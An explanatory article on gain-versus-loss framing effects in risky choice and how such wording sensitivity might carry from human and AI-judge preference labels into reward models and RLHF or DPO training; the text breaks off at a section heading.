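# Framing sensitivity of human and AI preference labels on risky outcomes

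## Gain and loss wording, and how preference labels train a model

A framing effect is a change in preference caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1980s, often with choices about risk. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when the options are described by what they will save, and a gamble when the options are described by what they will lose. The effect matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on records of which of two answers a person preferred. If the wording of a risk changes a person's preference, the record may reflect that change, and a model trained on many such records may become sensitive to wording in the same way.

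The standard demonstration is a problem about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined a disease likely to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved. A second group of 155 read the same cover story, but with the programmes described in terms of deaths.

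| Programme | Description | Survivors | Deaths | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe option) | 200 saved | 200 | 400 | 72% |
| B (gamble) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 600 or 0 | 0 or 600 | 28% |
| C (safe option) | 400 die | 200 | 400 | 22% |
| D (gamble) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 600 or 0 | 0 or 600 | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same, because each gives a one-in-three chance that everyone lives and a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. Under the gamble, an average of 1/3 × 600 = 200 people live and 2/3 × 600 = 400 die, the same numbers as under the safe option, where they are certain.

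Neither majority's choice looks like a mistake on its own. Kühberger (2023) explains in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* that standard decision theory allows a preference for A over B, since a person may value 200 certain survivors more than a one-in-three chance of 600. But that person should also choose C over D, and most of the second group chose D.

One measure of the reversal is the framing gap, which is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not observe anyone switching. If the two groups were alike, though, the shares imply that between 50% and 72% of such students would take the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*,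 add that the inconsistency persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes, and that people who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled and still want to keep both. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, the gap can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both.

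Description invariance is the principle that preferences should depend on the options and not on how they are described. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), apply it to any two descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, accept as the same problem. They consider it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. The principle lets researchers test a student or a language model for a framing effect by comparing answers to two wordings of one problem, without knowing whether the safe option or the gamble is the better policy.

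Kahneman and Tversky call a choice risk averse when a person takes a sure outcome over a gamble whose average is as good or better, and risk seeking when the person turns down a sure outcome for a gamble whose average is no better. The 1981 students were mostly risk averse when outcomes were described as lives saved and mostly risk seeking when they were described as lives lost. Kahneman and Tversky connect the switch to the reference point, the state against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. The wording "200 saved" encourages comparison with all 600 people dying, while "400 die" encourages comparison with nobody dying. Prospect theory is their account of how people value gains and losses relative to that point.

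### Three effects that are easy to confuse

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, in which gain or loss wording applies to a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The name comes from a typology by Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, who set it apart from attribute framing, where the wording applies to one feature of a single thing. Ground beef that is 80% lean is 20% fat. In an earlier experiment that Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, recall, people valued the "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more. Description invariance fails here too, but no one is choosing between certainty and chance, so the result is silent on attitudes to risk. (The typology has a third member, goal framing, which stresses either the benefits of acting or the costs of failing to act.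 Kühberger reports that meta-analyses find its effects very small and mostly insignificant.)

Some well-known experiments fall between the two. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 lived through the operation and its aftermath, and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients lived through the treatment, and 22 were alive after five years. When the figures were given as survivors, 18% of 217 respondents favoured radiation. A markedly larger share of a second group favoured it when the same figures were given as deaths. The wording describes features of the treatments, as with the beef, but both treatments are risky, so respondents have no safe option like the one in the disease problem.

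The reflection effect resembles framing, but it is a change in risk preference when real losses replace real gains, so the outcomes themselves differ. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical family at the time, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of these people, 80% chose the sure gain. When the choice was between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, only 8% chose the sure loss. Because winning 3,000 pounds and losing 3,000 pounds are different outcomes, a person can be cautious about gains and bold about losses without violating description invariance.

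If a language model's answer flips when a tester changes "win 3,000" to "lose 3,000", the tester has found reflection. To find a framing effect, the tester has to change the wording while holding the final outcomes fixed.

In another pair of problems from the same article, Kahneman and Tversky kept the final positions the same and showed how reflection can lead to inconsistent choices. One group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds, then chose between a sure gain of 500 more and an even chance of gaining 1,000 more. The other group imagined receiving 2,000 pounds, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups could end with 1,500 for certain or take an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group, 84% chose the safe option, compared with 31% in the second. Respondents apparently ignored the initial bonus and considered only the gain or loss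 that followed.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the classic recipe for adjusting a language model to people's preferences. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and follow instructions, then uses comparisons, a scoring model and a further round of training.

Suppose a user puts the disease problem to the model and asks which programme to fund. The model writes two responses, one recommending the safe option and the other the gamble, and a rater marks the better one. This mark is called a comparison label. In its simplest form, it records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It doesn't record the rater's reason, or which response the rater would have chosen if the prompt had described the outcomes in deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's students chose between programmes,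 while a rater chooses between pieces of advice, so only data on raters can show whether the 1981 pattern carries over.

A reward model turns a large set of labels into a score for any response. Developers usually build one by giving a language model a small extra output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. To fit it they need an assumption that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In words: each response has a hidden strength, and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is its share of their combined strength. In symbols, with strength written as exp(r) so that a score can be any number:

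P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that one option is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

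The formula can also be inverted to get score differences from shares. If raters split over the two responses as the students split over the programmes, the response recommending the safe option would score ln(72/28), or about 0.94 points, higher than the other under gain wording and about 1.27 points lower under loss wording.

Fitting the reward model means making the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimises the average, over all labels, of

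−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair contributes 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss does not compare scores across two wordings of one problem and does not enforce description invariance. A reward model will have that property only if it comes from the labels or from the way the model generalises from them.

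The last step trains the policy, the model that answers users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers also penalise changes to the policy. They maximise the average score minus β times a penalty that measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this step. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily.

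Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For the objective just described, mathematicians can write down the best policy exactly: it is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that relation around expresses the score through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

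where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one score is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry uses nothing except differences. The developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss above and train directly on the labels, widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward model, an implicit one inside the policy. Leaving out the separate scorer does not make the labels any less important.

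The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and chooses between them. Its choice is used in training just as a human label would be. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now come from a strong model that picks winners and losers among other models' responses. These judges have known biases. GPT-4, for example, favours longer responses and responses that resemble its own, which slightly raises the odds that a chosen response comes from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style. A judge that favoured the safe option only under gain wording would likewise introduce that bias into the labels.

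Some developers build preference data without having a human or AI judge which response is better. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released language models, developers used a large Qwen model's responses as the chosen ones and a very small Qwen model's responses as the rejected ones. The wording of a risk can affect such data only by changing what the two models write.

Whether framing sensitivity passes along this chain involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Do comparison labels change when the same risk is worded as a gain or as a loss? Do reward model scores and AI judges' verdicts change too? Does a policy trained on those labels or scores show a framing gap that it would not otherwise have had? The last question requires a comparison with how the policy would behave without that training, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of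 human writing before any rater sees its responses, and it may have picked up the pattern there.

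## Why wording changes choices, and whether that is a mistake

Few psychologists doubt that the framing gap exists, but they disagree about its cause. Some think the wording misleads people who take the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other. Others think these people have noticed a real difference between the two versions. The cause matters to developers who train models on such choices, because a label that records a mistake should be handled differently from one that records a considered preference.

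### Prospect theory, worked through

In prospect theory, the leading explanation, the value of an outcome depends on its distance from the reference point, on a scale that flattens as the distance grows. Kühberger gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, with the median values they estimated:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of size x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of size x

Because the exponent is below 1, saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200. Likewise, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size.

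To apply the formula to the disease problem, we assume that readers compare outcomes with 600 deaths under gain wording and with no deaths under loss wording. The value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. An outcome that matches the reference point has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.

| Wording | Safe option | Gamble | Higher value |
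|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | v(200) ≈ 106 | 1/3 × v(600) ≈ 1/3 × 278 ≈ 93 | Safe option |
| Loss | v(−400) ≈ −2.25 × 195 ≈ −439 | 2/3 × v(−600) ≈ −2.25 × 186 ≈ −418 | Gamble |

Loss aversion does not explain this reversal, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss version and so cancels. Without it, the sure loss is valued at −195 and the gamble at −186, so the gamble still has the higher value. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates that puts the average factor at 1.955. Using that factor changes the two values to about −381 and −363 but does not change their order.

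With an exponent of 1, the options tie at 200 under gain wording and at −900 under loss wording, so the reversal comes from the curvature of the value function together with the shift in reference point. A reader who measured from 600 deaths in both versions would value the safe option at 106 and the gamble at 93 each time, and would choose the safe option twice. Loss aversion would matter if one of the programmes mixed gains with losses, but none does.

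The calculation uses the stated probabilities. In the full theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. Underweighting a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths makes the gamble look even better under loss wording. The 1992 version also implies that the usual pattern reverses at low probabilities, with people gambling for gains and avoiding risk for losses. Kühberger reports that a meta-analysis of framing experiments found no such reversal.

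Prospect theory also explains little about why people differ. Taken literally, its values of 106 for the safe option and 93 for the gamble imply that everyone should take the safe option, but more than a quarter of the 1981 students who saw that version did not. Kühberger points out that researchers usually test their results against an even split and count a clear departure from it as a success for prospect theory. A test against a unanimous choice would reject prospect theory too. In 2023 Huizenga and colleagues formalized and compared four models of framing, and found that a hybrid of several models fit most of their participants.

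Experiments on animals give some independent support to the idea that choices depend on a reference point, since animals read no descriptions. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) describes one in which 14 starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven after pecking a key. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Those amounts were an improvement for birds used to one pellet and a disappointment for birds used to seven. The starlings' choices depended on the reference point much as people's do, and similar experiments found the same in rats, capuchin monkeys and apes, though other researchers dispute whether the animals were framing outcomes at all. Even if they were, the birds' reference point came from what they had eaten, so the experiment doesn't show whether the words "200 saved" can move a human reader's reference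 point in the same way.

### Some saved, or perhaps none

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people choose based on the gist of a problem, the simplest meaning that tells the options apart, and use exact numbers only when the gist doesn't separate them. Under gain wording, the gist of the safe option is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that either some or none will. The contrast is between some people being saved and none being saved, which favours the safe option. Under loss wording, the contrast is between some people dying and nobody dying, which favours the gamble.

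Both theories predict the usual gap in the disease problem. In 2010 Kühberger and Tanner distinguished between the two theories by deleting parts of the gamble's description. Their 558 participants, from the United States, Germany and other parts of Europe, chose between options in four scenarios about environmental risks. In one, a kidney disease threatened 12 species of fish. The safe option saved four species, and the gamble had a one-third chance of saving all 12 and a two-thirds chance of saving none.

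Some participants read the complete gamble. Others read it without the outcome in which none survive (under gain wording) or none die (under loss wording). In prospect theory that outcome is worth zero, so the sums above don't change and the gap should remain. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the gap to the word "none". Without it, both options reduce to "some saved" or to "some die", so the gap should vanish. A last group read only the "none" part of the gamble, where both theories predict a large gap.

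Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China, using translations of the original materials. The percentages below are the shares of people who chose the gamble. The framing gap is the percentage under the loss wording minus the percentage under the gain wording.

| Description of the gamble | 2010, gain | 2010, loss | Gap (points) | 2021, gain | 2021, loss | Gap (points) |
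|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% | 31 | 44.0% | 64.7% | 20.7 |
| "None" part deleted | 52% | 48% | −4 | 57.2% | 53.6% | −3.6 |
| Only the "none" part | 23% | 78% | 55 | 30.7% | 76.5% | 45.8 |

In both experiments, the gap disappeared where fuzzy-trace theory predicts it should. Zhou and colleagues then varied the gamble's chance of success between 25%, 47% and 72% with 892 new participants, and found no significant gap at any of these levels when the "none" part was missing.

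In a third experiment, with 906 people, the researchers made the gamble better or worse on average than the safe option. In the least favourable case, the safe option protected 10 children and the gamble protected an average of 8. With the complete description, 44% still took the gamble under gain wording and 70% under loss wording. They found no overall effect of the averages on choices, and take this as a sign that people were working with simplified quantities.

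These experiments count against prospect theory only if people take an unstated outcome to be zero. A reader told only that there is a one-third chance of saving all 12 species may suppose that some will survive even if the gamble fails. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, notes that prospect theory has no rule for what people infer from an incomplete description. If they infer something other than zero, the value of the gamble changes, and so does the theory's prediction.

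### Missing halves and "at least 200"

Deleting part of the gamble draws attention to the odd fact that the original problem already describes its safe option incompletely. Under gain wording, the reader learns that 200 people will be saved but nothing about the other 400, while under loss wording the reader learns only about the 400. Both versions describe the gamble's good and bad results.

In 2015, Tombu and Mandel proposed an explanation based on this imbalance, called the explicated valence account. On this account, people prefer the safe option under gain wording because its description is purely good, while the gamble's is mixed. Under loss wording, the safe option's description is purely bad, so they prefer the gamble, whose description is still mixed. The account also explains the results when the "none" part is deleted, since both options then have good descriptions or both have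 bad ones.

If the imbalance alone caused the gap, completing the safe option would remove it, and for a long time it seemed to. Kühberger found no framing effect in 1995 when he told people both how many would be saved and how many would not, and several later experiments had the same result. Druckman also found no effect in 2001, using a safe option under which 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. Kühberger observes that this wording both adds the missing number and puts "die" alongside "saved", so Druckman's result cannot show which addition mattered.

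Mandel has proposed another reason why an incomplete description might matter. In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the safe option under gain wording might save 250 or 300 people, more than the gamble's average of 200. Under loss wording, "at least 400 will die" allows for more deaths, so the gamble has the better average. Readers who understand the sentences this way are comparing different outcomes in the two versions, so they can switch choices without violating description invariance.

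Mandel tested the idea in 2014. When he asked 147 participants how they had understood the numbers, 64% of those who saw an incomplete description reported reading them as "at least" and 30% as exact. The usual framing effect appeared among participants who read the numbers as "at least" but not among those who read them as exact. In another experiment, with 228 participants, he added "at least" or "exactly" to the options, and the effect depended on which he added.

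Both results were challenged. In the title of a post on their research blog, Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson called the effect "robust to precise wording", and Mandel published a reply. Chick, Reyna and Corbin trained participants to fill in whatever a description left out, and also concluded that the framing effect persists once the ambiguity is removed. Mandel's first experiment has a further weakness because participants chose their own interpretation. Those who read "200" as "at least 200" may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

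Most of these experiments tried only a few combinations of descriptions, but *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tried them all. The description of each option can include its good side, its bad side or both, which makes nine combinations under each wording and 81 ways of pairing a gain version with a loss version. The experimenters assigned each participant to one combination and gave them four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

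The gap changed with the descriptions, as the explicated valence account implies, but it did not disappear when the two versions matched. In a poster on the same research, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) put the effect with complete descriptions at about half the size of the standard one.

That finding contradicted the earlier work and rested on only 97 people, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. He matched them to census figures for gender, race, ethnicity, region and income, although people with little formal education were still underrepresented. He also randomised which option appeared first, since the safe option had always come first in the earlier experiment. He gave 477 participants the complete descriptions. The table shows the shares choosing the gamble, and its descriptions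 use the numbers from the classic disease problem in place of those that participants saw.

| What the descriptions mention | Gain wording | Loss wording | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem: safe option incomplete, gamble complete | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance none saved"; "400 die" against "1/3 chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
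| "400 not saved" against "1/3 chance 600 saved"; "200 do not die" against "2/3 chance 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

In the last two rows, one option is described favorably and the other unfavorably, and most people choose the one that sounds good. The third row alone could therefore give the impression that wording almost completely controls people's attitude to risk. The second row is the fairest test of framing itself, because everyone has the same facts about both options. It still shows a statistically significant gap of 9.9 points, although a majority took the safe option under both wordings.

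DeKay attributes the earlier null results partly to small samples. Those experiments typically had fewer than 100 participants given complete descriptions, too few to reliably detect an effect this small. Differences between countries, scenarios and procedures may also have contributed.

The remaining gap is hard to explain with most of the theories. When the description is complete, "200 saved" can't mean "at least 200 saved", because 200 saved and 400 not saved already account for all 600 people. In fuzzy-trace theory, the extra information creates competing contrasts that cancel out. The simplest version of the valence account scores a good description +1, a bad one −1 and a mixed one 0, then subtracts the safe option's score from the gamble's. With complete descriptions the difference is zero under both wordings, so there should be no gap.

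DeKay explained the results better by adjusting these scores. He reasoned that "400 people will not be saved" is bad, but perhaps less bad than "no people will be saved", so he let such negations count for less in the safe option. The best-fitting adjustment moved "400 people will not be saved" from −1 to −0.23, and "200 people will not die" from +1 to +0.23. A complete description scores the average of its good and bad halves, so the complete safe option gets +0.39 under gain wording and −0.39 under loss wording, while the gamble stays at zero. The resulting gap is 39% as large as the standard one on the model's scale, and the adjustment removed the unexplained remainder. DeKay had not registered this version in advance, and he estimated the size of the adjustment from the same results he wanted to explain. But the same adjustment also removed the remainder in the two earlier samples, so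 it is less likely to be an artifact of fitting one sample.

Prospect theory could still explain the gap that remains when the descriptions are complete. Those descriptions use "saved" in one version and "die" in the other, and these words could still move the reference point. But prospect theory has no rule for valuing "400 people will not be saved" once a reader is measuring in lives saved, so DeKay's experiment can neither confirm nor exclude this explanation. The experiment does establish that incomplete descriptions account for a good part of the classic gap.

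### The argument that framing is a mistake

The case against people who switch has a simple structure:

1. The gain and loss versions describe the same options.
2. The chooser knows that they do.
3. A rational preference depends only on the options' outcomes and their probabilities.
4. So a chooser who prefers the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other is irrational.

The "at least" reading is one objection to the first premise, and complete descriptions are the obvious way to answer it. Another objection applies even when the descriptions are complete. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, and information equivalent if a listener would learn the same relevant things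 from either one. An 85% survival rate and a 15% mortality rate are logically equivalent, but speakers don't choose between the phrases at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice.

Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one into the other until both were half full. When then asked for "a half-empty cup", participants were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. The phrase evidently carried information about the cup's past as well as its contents.

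Speakers reveal their opinions in a similar way. An earlier study found that people playing supervisors gave a larger budget to a research team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a team to a manager, and found that participants were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. A manager who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team, so giving it more money is a sensible response to the wording.

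Leong and colleagues then tested whether inferences of this kind cause the framing effect. Participants valued a basketball player more highly when they read that he had made 40% of his shots than when they read that he had missed 60%. A second group estimated how a typical player performs. They gave lower estimates after the "made" wording, which implied that this player was better than most. A third group saw both percentages for the player, together with one of those estimates. They valued him more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to reproduce the effect. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect for the player, but the usual effect for an unfamiliar medical treatment.

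This is good evidence that attribute framing can be reasonable, but it transfers poorly to the disease problem. The same wording applies to both options there, so a general impression that the speaker is optimistic doesn't favor either one. The speaker's choice of "saved" would have to be evidence for the safe option in particular, and "die" evidence for the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established such a pattern for risky choices. They also doubt that the "at least" reading excuses framing effects in general, because it seems implausible for money. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem with the 1,000-pound and 2,000-pound bonuses, few people would take a sure gain of 500 to mean 500 or more.

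The second premise, that the chooser knows the versions are equivalent, is false in most experiments, because each person sees only one version. In response, Kahneman proposed that decision makers consider both versions and judge for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. He and Tversky expected people to want consistency and reported that people did, but they published no figures.

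In 1993, Frisch asked participants who had switched between the two versions of the disease problem whether the versions should be treated alike. In one experiment 69% agreed, and in another 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues later gave every participant both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Under gain wording, 71% chose the safe option, compared with 55% under loss wording. About 20% of participants showed the framing effect individually.

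The researchers then showed participants the versions side by side, told them that only the wording differed, and asked them to rate how reasonable it was to answer the versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among people who had shown the effect, and 0.1 among the rest. Reading arguments for and against description invariance changed almost nothing.

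By Kahneman's own standard, people who see both versions and stand by both answers are not being incoherent. It is less clear how much weight their verdict deserves, because those who had switched may have been defending what they had just done. The figures also come only from the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and McKenzie and colleagues mention that Nielsen and Rehbeck took another approach and got rather different results. Still, little published evidence supports the claim that people who switch generally regret it.

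### Whether outcomes are all that matters

If a person knows that the descriptions are equivalent and sees no need to choose consistently, the dispute is about the third premise. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under different descriptions, even when you know they describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the act as obeying Artemis or as murdering his child. Both descriptions are true, and each gives him a reason that the other leaves out, so he would decide badly if he considered only one. Bermúdez considers the ability to move between such perspectives part of being rational.

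Kühberger replies that we need not accept this argument for descriptions that differ only in their arithmetic. Obedience and murder bring different considerations to mind, but a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure seem to bring up the same ones. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez but note that he applies his framework to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and does not use it to explain simple risky-choice framing.

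One could try to extend it by supposing that a person wants both to guarantee that some people live and to give everyone a chance, and that "200 saved" brings the first aim to mind while "400 die" brings the second. This is close to the argument that McKenzie and colleagues gave their participants. But a person can have both aims in either version. Someone with Bermúdez's flexibility ought to notice both, whichever version comes first, and then it is hard to see why the choice should still depend on the wording.

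A more general objection is that the argument assumes one option really is better for the person choosing. Without that assumption, it doesn't follow that someone who switches has chosen badly at least once. Decision theorists base the assumption on an axiom called completeness, which says that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues think that rationality does not require completeness. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which they would be equally happy to buy it or leave it.

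A person who is exactly indifferent between two programmes should choose either one if it is improved to save an extra life, but a person with no settled preference may still have none after the improvement. The same can happen when someone's values are imprecise. If a person thinks one feature of an option matters between two and three times as much as another, an option scoring 5 on both features is better than one scoring 4 and 6, because the lost point on the first feature always outweighs the gained point on the second. Against an option scoring 4 and 7.5, the ranking depends on the exact weight. The person may not have an exact weight, in which case neither choice goes against their values.

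In the disease problem, this means a person may take the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other without choosing wrongly in either. People who care only about average outcomes could also switch without error, because both options save an average of 200. But the experiment by Zhou and colleagues with unequal averages suggests that this second justification is not enough to account for the switching. Someone who cared only about averages would have chosen to protect 10 children for certain over an average of 8 under both wordings, yet the gap between wordings was still 26 points. That gap fits incomplete preferences, but it fits fuzzy-trace theory just as well, since people who ignore the numbers won't respond to a change in them.

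Even someone with incomplete preferences can make a combination of choices that is a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues concede that two answers can be harmless separately but leave a person worse off together. They cite a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which people faced a gain problem followed by a loss problem. Taking the sure gain and then the risky loss added up to a slightly worse gamble than choosing the opposite option in both. Nobody would prefer the worse gamble, whatever their values. Letting the wording settle what a person's values leave open also raises a practical worry, because it gives the decision to whoever writes the question.

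### What a reward model should aim for

These disagreements imply different ways to train a reward model. If the switch is a mistake, the difference in reward between the response recommending the safe option and its rival should be the same under both wordings. Description invariance does not determine how large that difference should be or which response should score higher, so the developer needs some other basis for deciding. Labels collected with complete descriptions are a natural candidate, but DeKay's remaining gap of 9.9 points suggests that even those may not agree across wordings.

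If raters instead understood "200 saved" as "at least 200", their labels are accurate judgements about two different problems. Making the reward model score both wordings the same would apply the raters' judgement of each problem to the other. To learn what people think about exactly 200 survivors, a developer has to write a prompt that says "exactly 200" and collect new labels.

When wording conveys information, a good score should sometimes change with it. A patient who asks about a treatment with a 15% death rate may have heard about it from a doctor who thinks poorly of it, so a rater may be right to prefer a more cautious answer. That preference is not justified if a developer produced the prompt by swapping words in a template, because the wording then doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the treatment. Whether the score should change therefore depends on where the prompt came from,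 which the basic comparison label does not record.

Incomplete preferences are the hardest case to represent. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it must either rank one response above the other or treat them as equal. Equal scores represent indifference, and any increase in one score, however small, makes that response the predicted choice. But a rater with no settled preference might still choose either response after one is slightly improved. To capture that, a developer would need something other than a single score, such as a range of acceptable scores for each response. On Bermúdez's view, the better target might be a different response that sets out both ways of seeing the choice and leaves the user to weigh them.

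The developer also can't simply filter out the mistaken labels. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve on. The first is to look for a specific misconception behind the choice, the second is to ask people how confident they are in it, and the third is to check whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively worse. The methods identified different choices and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate. A developer could therefore end up with a different reward model depending on which method they used to clean the labels.

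## How framing enters comparison labels from people

The most direct way to measure framing in preference data would be to give raters the same risky problem in gain and loss wording, with the same two model responses each time, and count how many change their choice. Psychologists have run this experiment, but with programmes instead of model responses. AI researchers have checked whether annotators rate reworded prompts consistently, but the rewording did not switch between gains and losses. Neither kind of study shows how often gain or loss wording changes a pairwise label on a risky choice.

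### Where the wording can act

Suppose a council asks a model how to protect 90 houses from a flood. A wall would certainly keep 30 of them dry. A pump has a one-third chance of keeping all 90 dry and a two-thirds chance of keeping none dry. One response recommends the wall, the other recommends the pump, and a rater marks the better one. Wording can influence the rater in four places.

| Place | One version | Another version |
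|---|---|---|
| The scenario | "30 of the 90 houses will stay dry" | "60 of the 90 houses will flood" |
| The responses | "The wall guarantees 30 dry homes" | "The wall gives up 60 homes" |
| The question to the rater | "Which response is better?" | "Which response is worse?" |
| The rater's reference point | Guidelines that ask for responses that "help people" | Guidelines that ask for responses that "prevent harm" |

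Changing the scenario most closely resembles the disease problem, because both responses answer the same prompt and only the description of the outcomes changes. If raters behave like Tversky and Kahneman's students, more of them will prefer the response recommending the wall when the council describes the outcomes in terms of houses that stay dry. But a rater who would personally choose the wall may mark the other response as better because it explains the odds more clearly.

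Wording in the responses can have a larger influence, because each response can frame its option differently. One might mention only the homes that the wall saves, and the other only the chance that the pump saves none. When DeKay described one option favourably and the other unfavourably, the gap reached 71 points. But a rater may have a good reason to react to such wording. A response that mentions the 30 dry homes but not the 60 flooded ones is less complete, and a rater who marks it down for that is not showing a framing effect. To isolate framing, an experimenter would need two complete responses that differ only in wording.

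People's comparison labels may depend on whether they are asked which response is better or which is worse, even though rejecting one of two responses leaves the other. Experiments published by the psychologist Eldar Shafir in 1993 suggest this. In one, people imagined serving on the jury in a custody case. One parent was unremarkable in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When Shafir asked who should get custody, 64% named the second parent. When he asked who should be denied custody, 55% named the same parent. These shares add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the question made no difference. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject, and that the second parent offered more of both.

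The pump resembles that parent because it could save every house or none. A rater asked to pick the better response might focus on the chance of saving all 90 houses, while a rater asked to pick the worse one might focus on the chance of losing them all. But the evidence for Shafir's effect has weakened. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated his eight problems in 2021 with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results like his, two gave the opposite, and four showed no effect. The wording of the question may still matter, but developers can't predict which way it will shift the labels.

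The rater's reference point is the hardest influence to observe. A rater who has just read ten prompts about towns that lost everything may see 30 dry houses as a gain, while one who has read about towns that escaped undamaged may see 60 flooded houses as a loss. Guidelines could also affect the reference point, since a rater told to prevent harm may compare every outcome with no harm at all. These are extrapolations from prospect theory, which doesn't specify how instructions to raters set a reference point.

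A developer can later search the stored prompt and responses for gain and loss wording. But the basic label doesn't include the question the rater was asked, the guidelines, or what the rater read just before, so a developer who wants to check whether these influenced the label has to record them separately.

### How far people move

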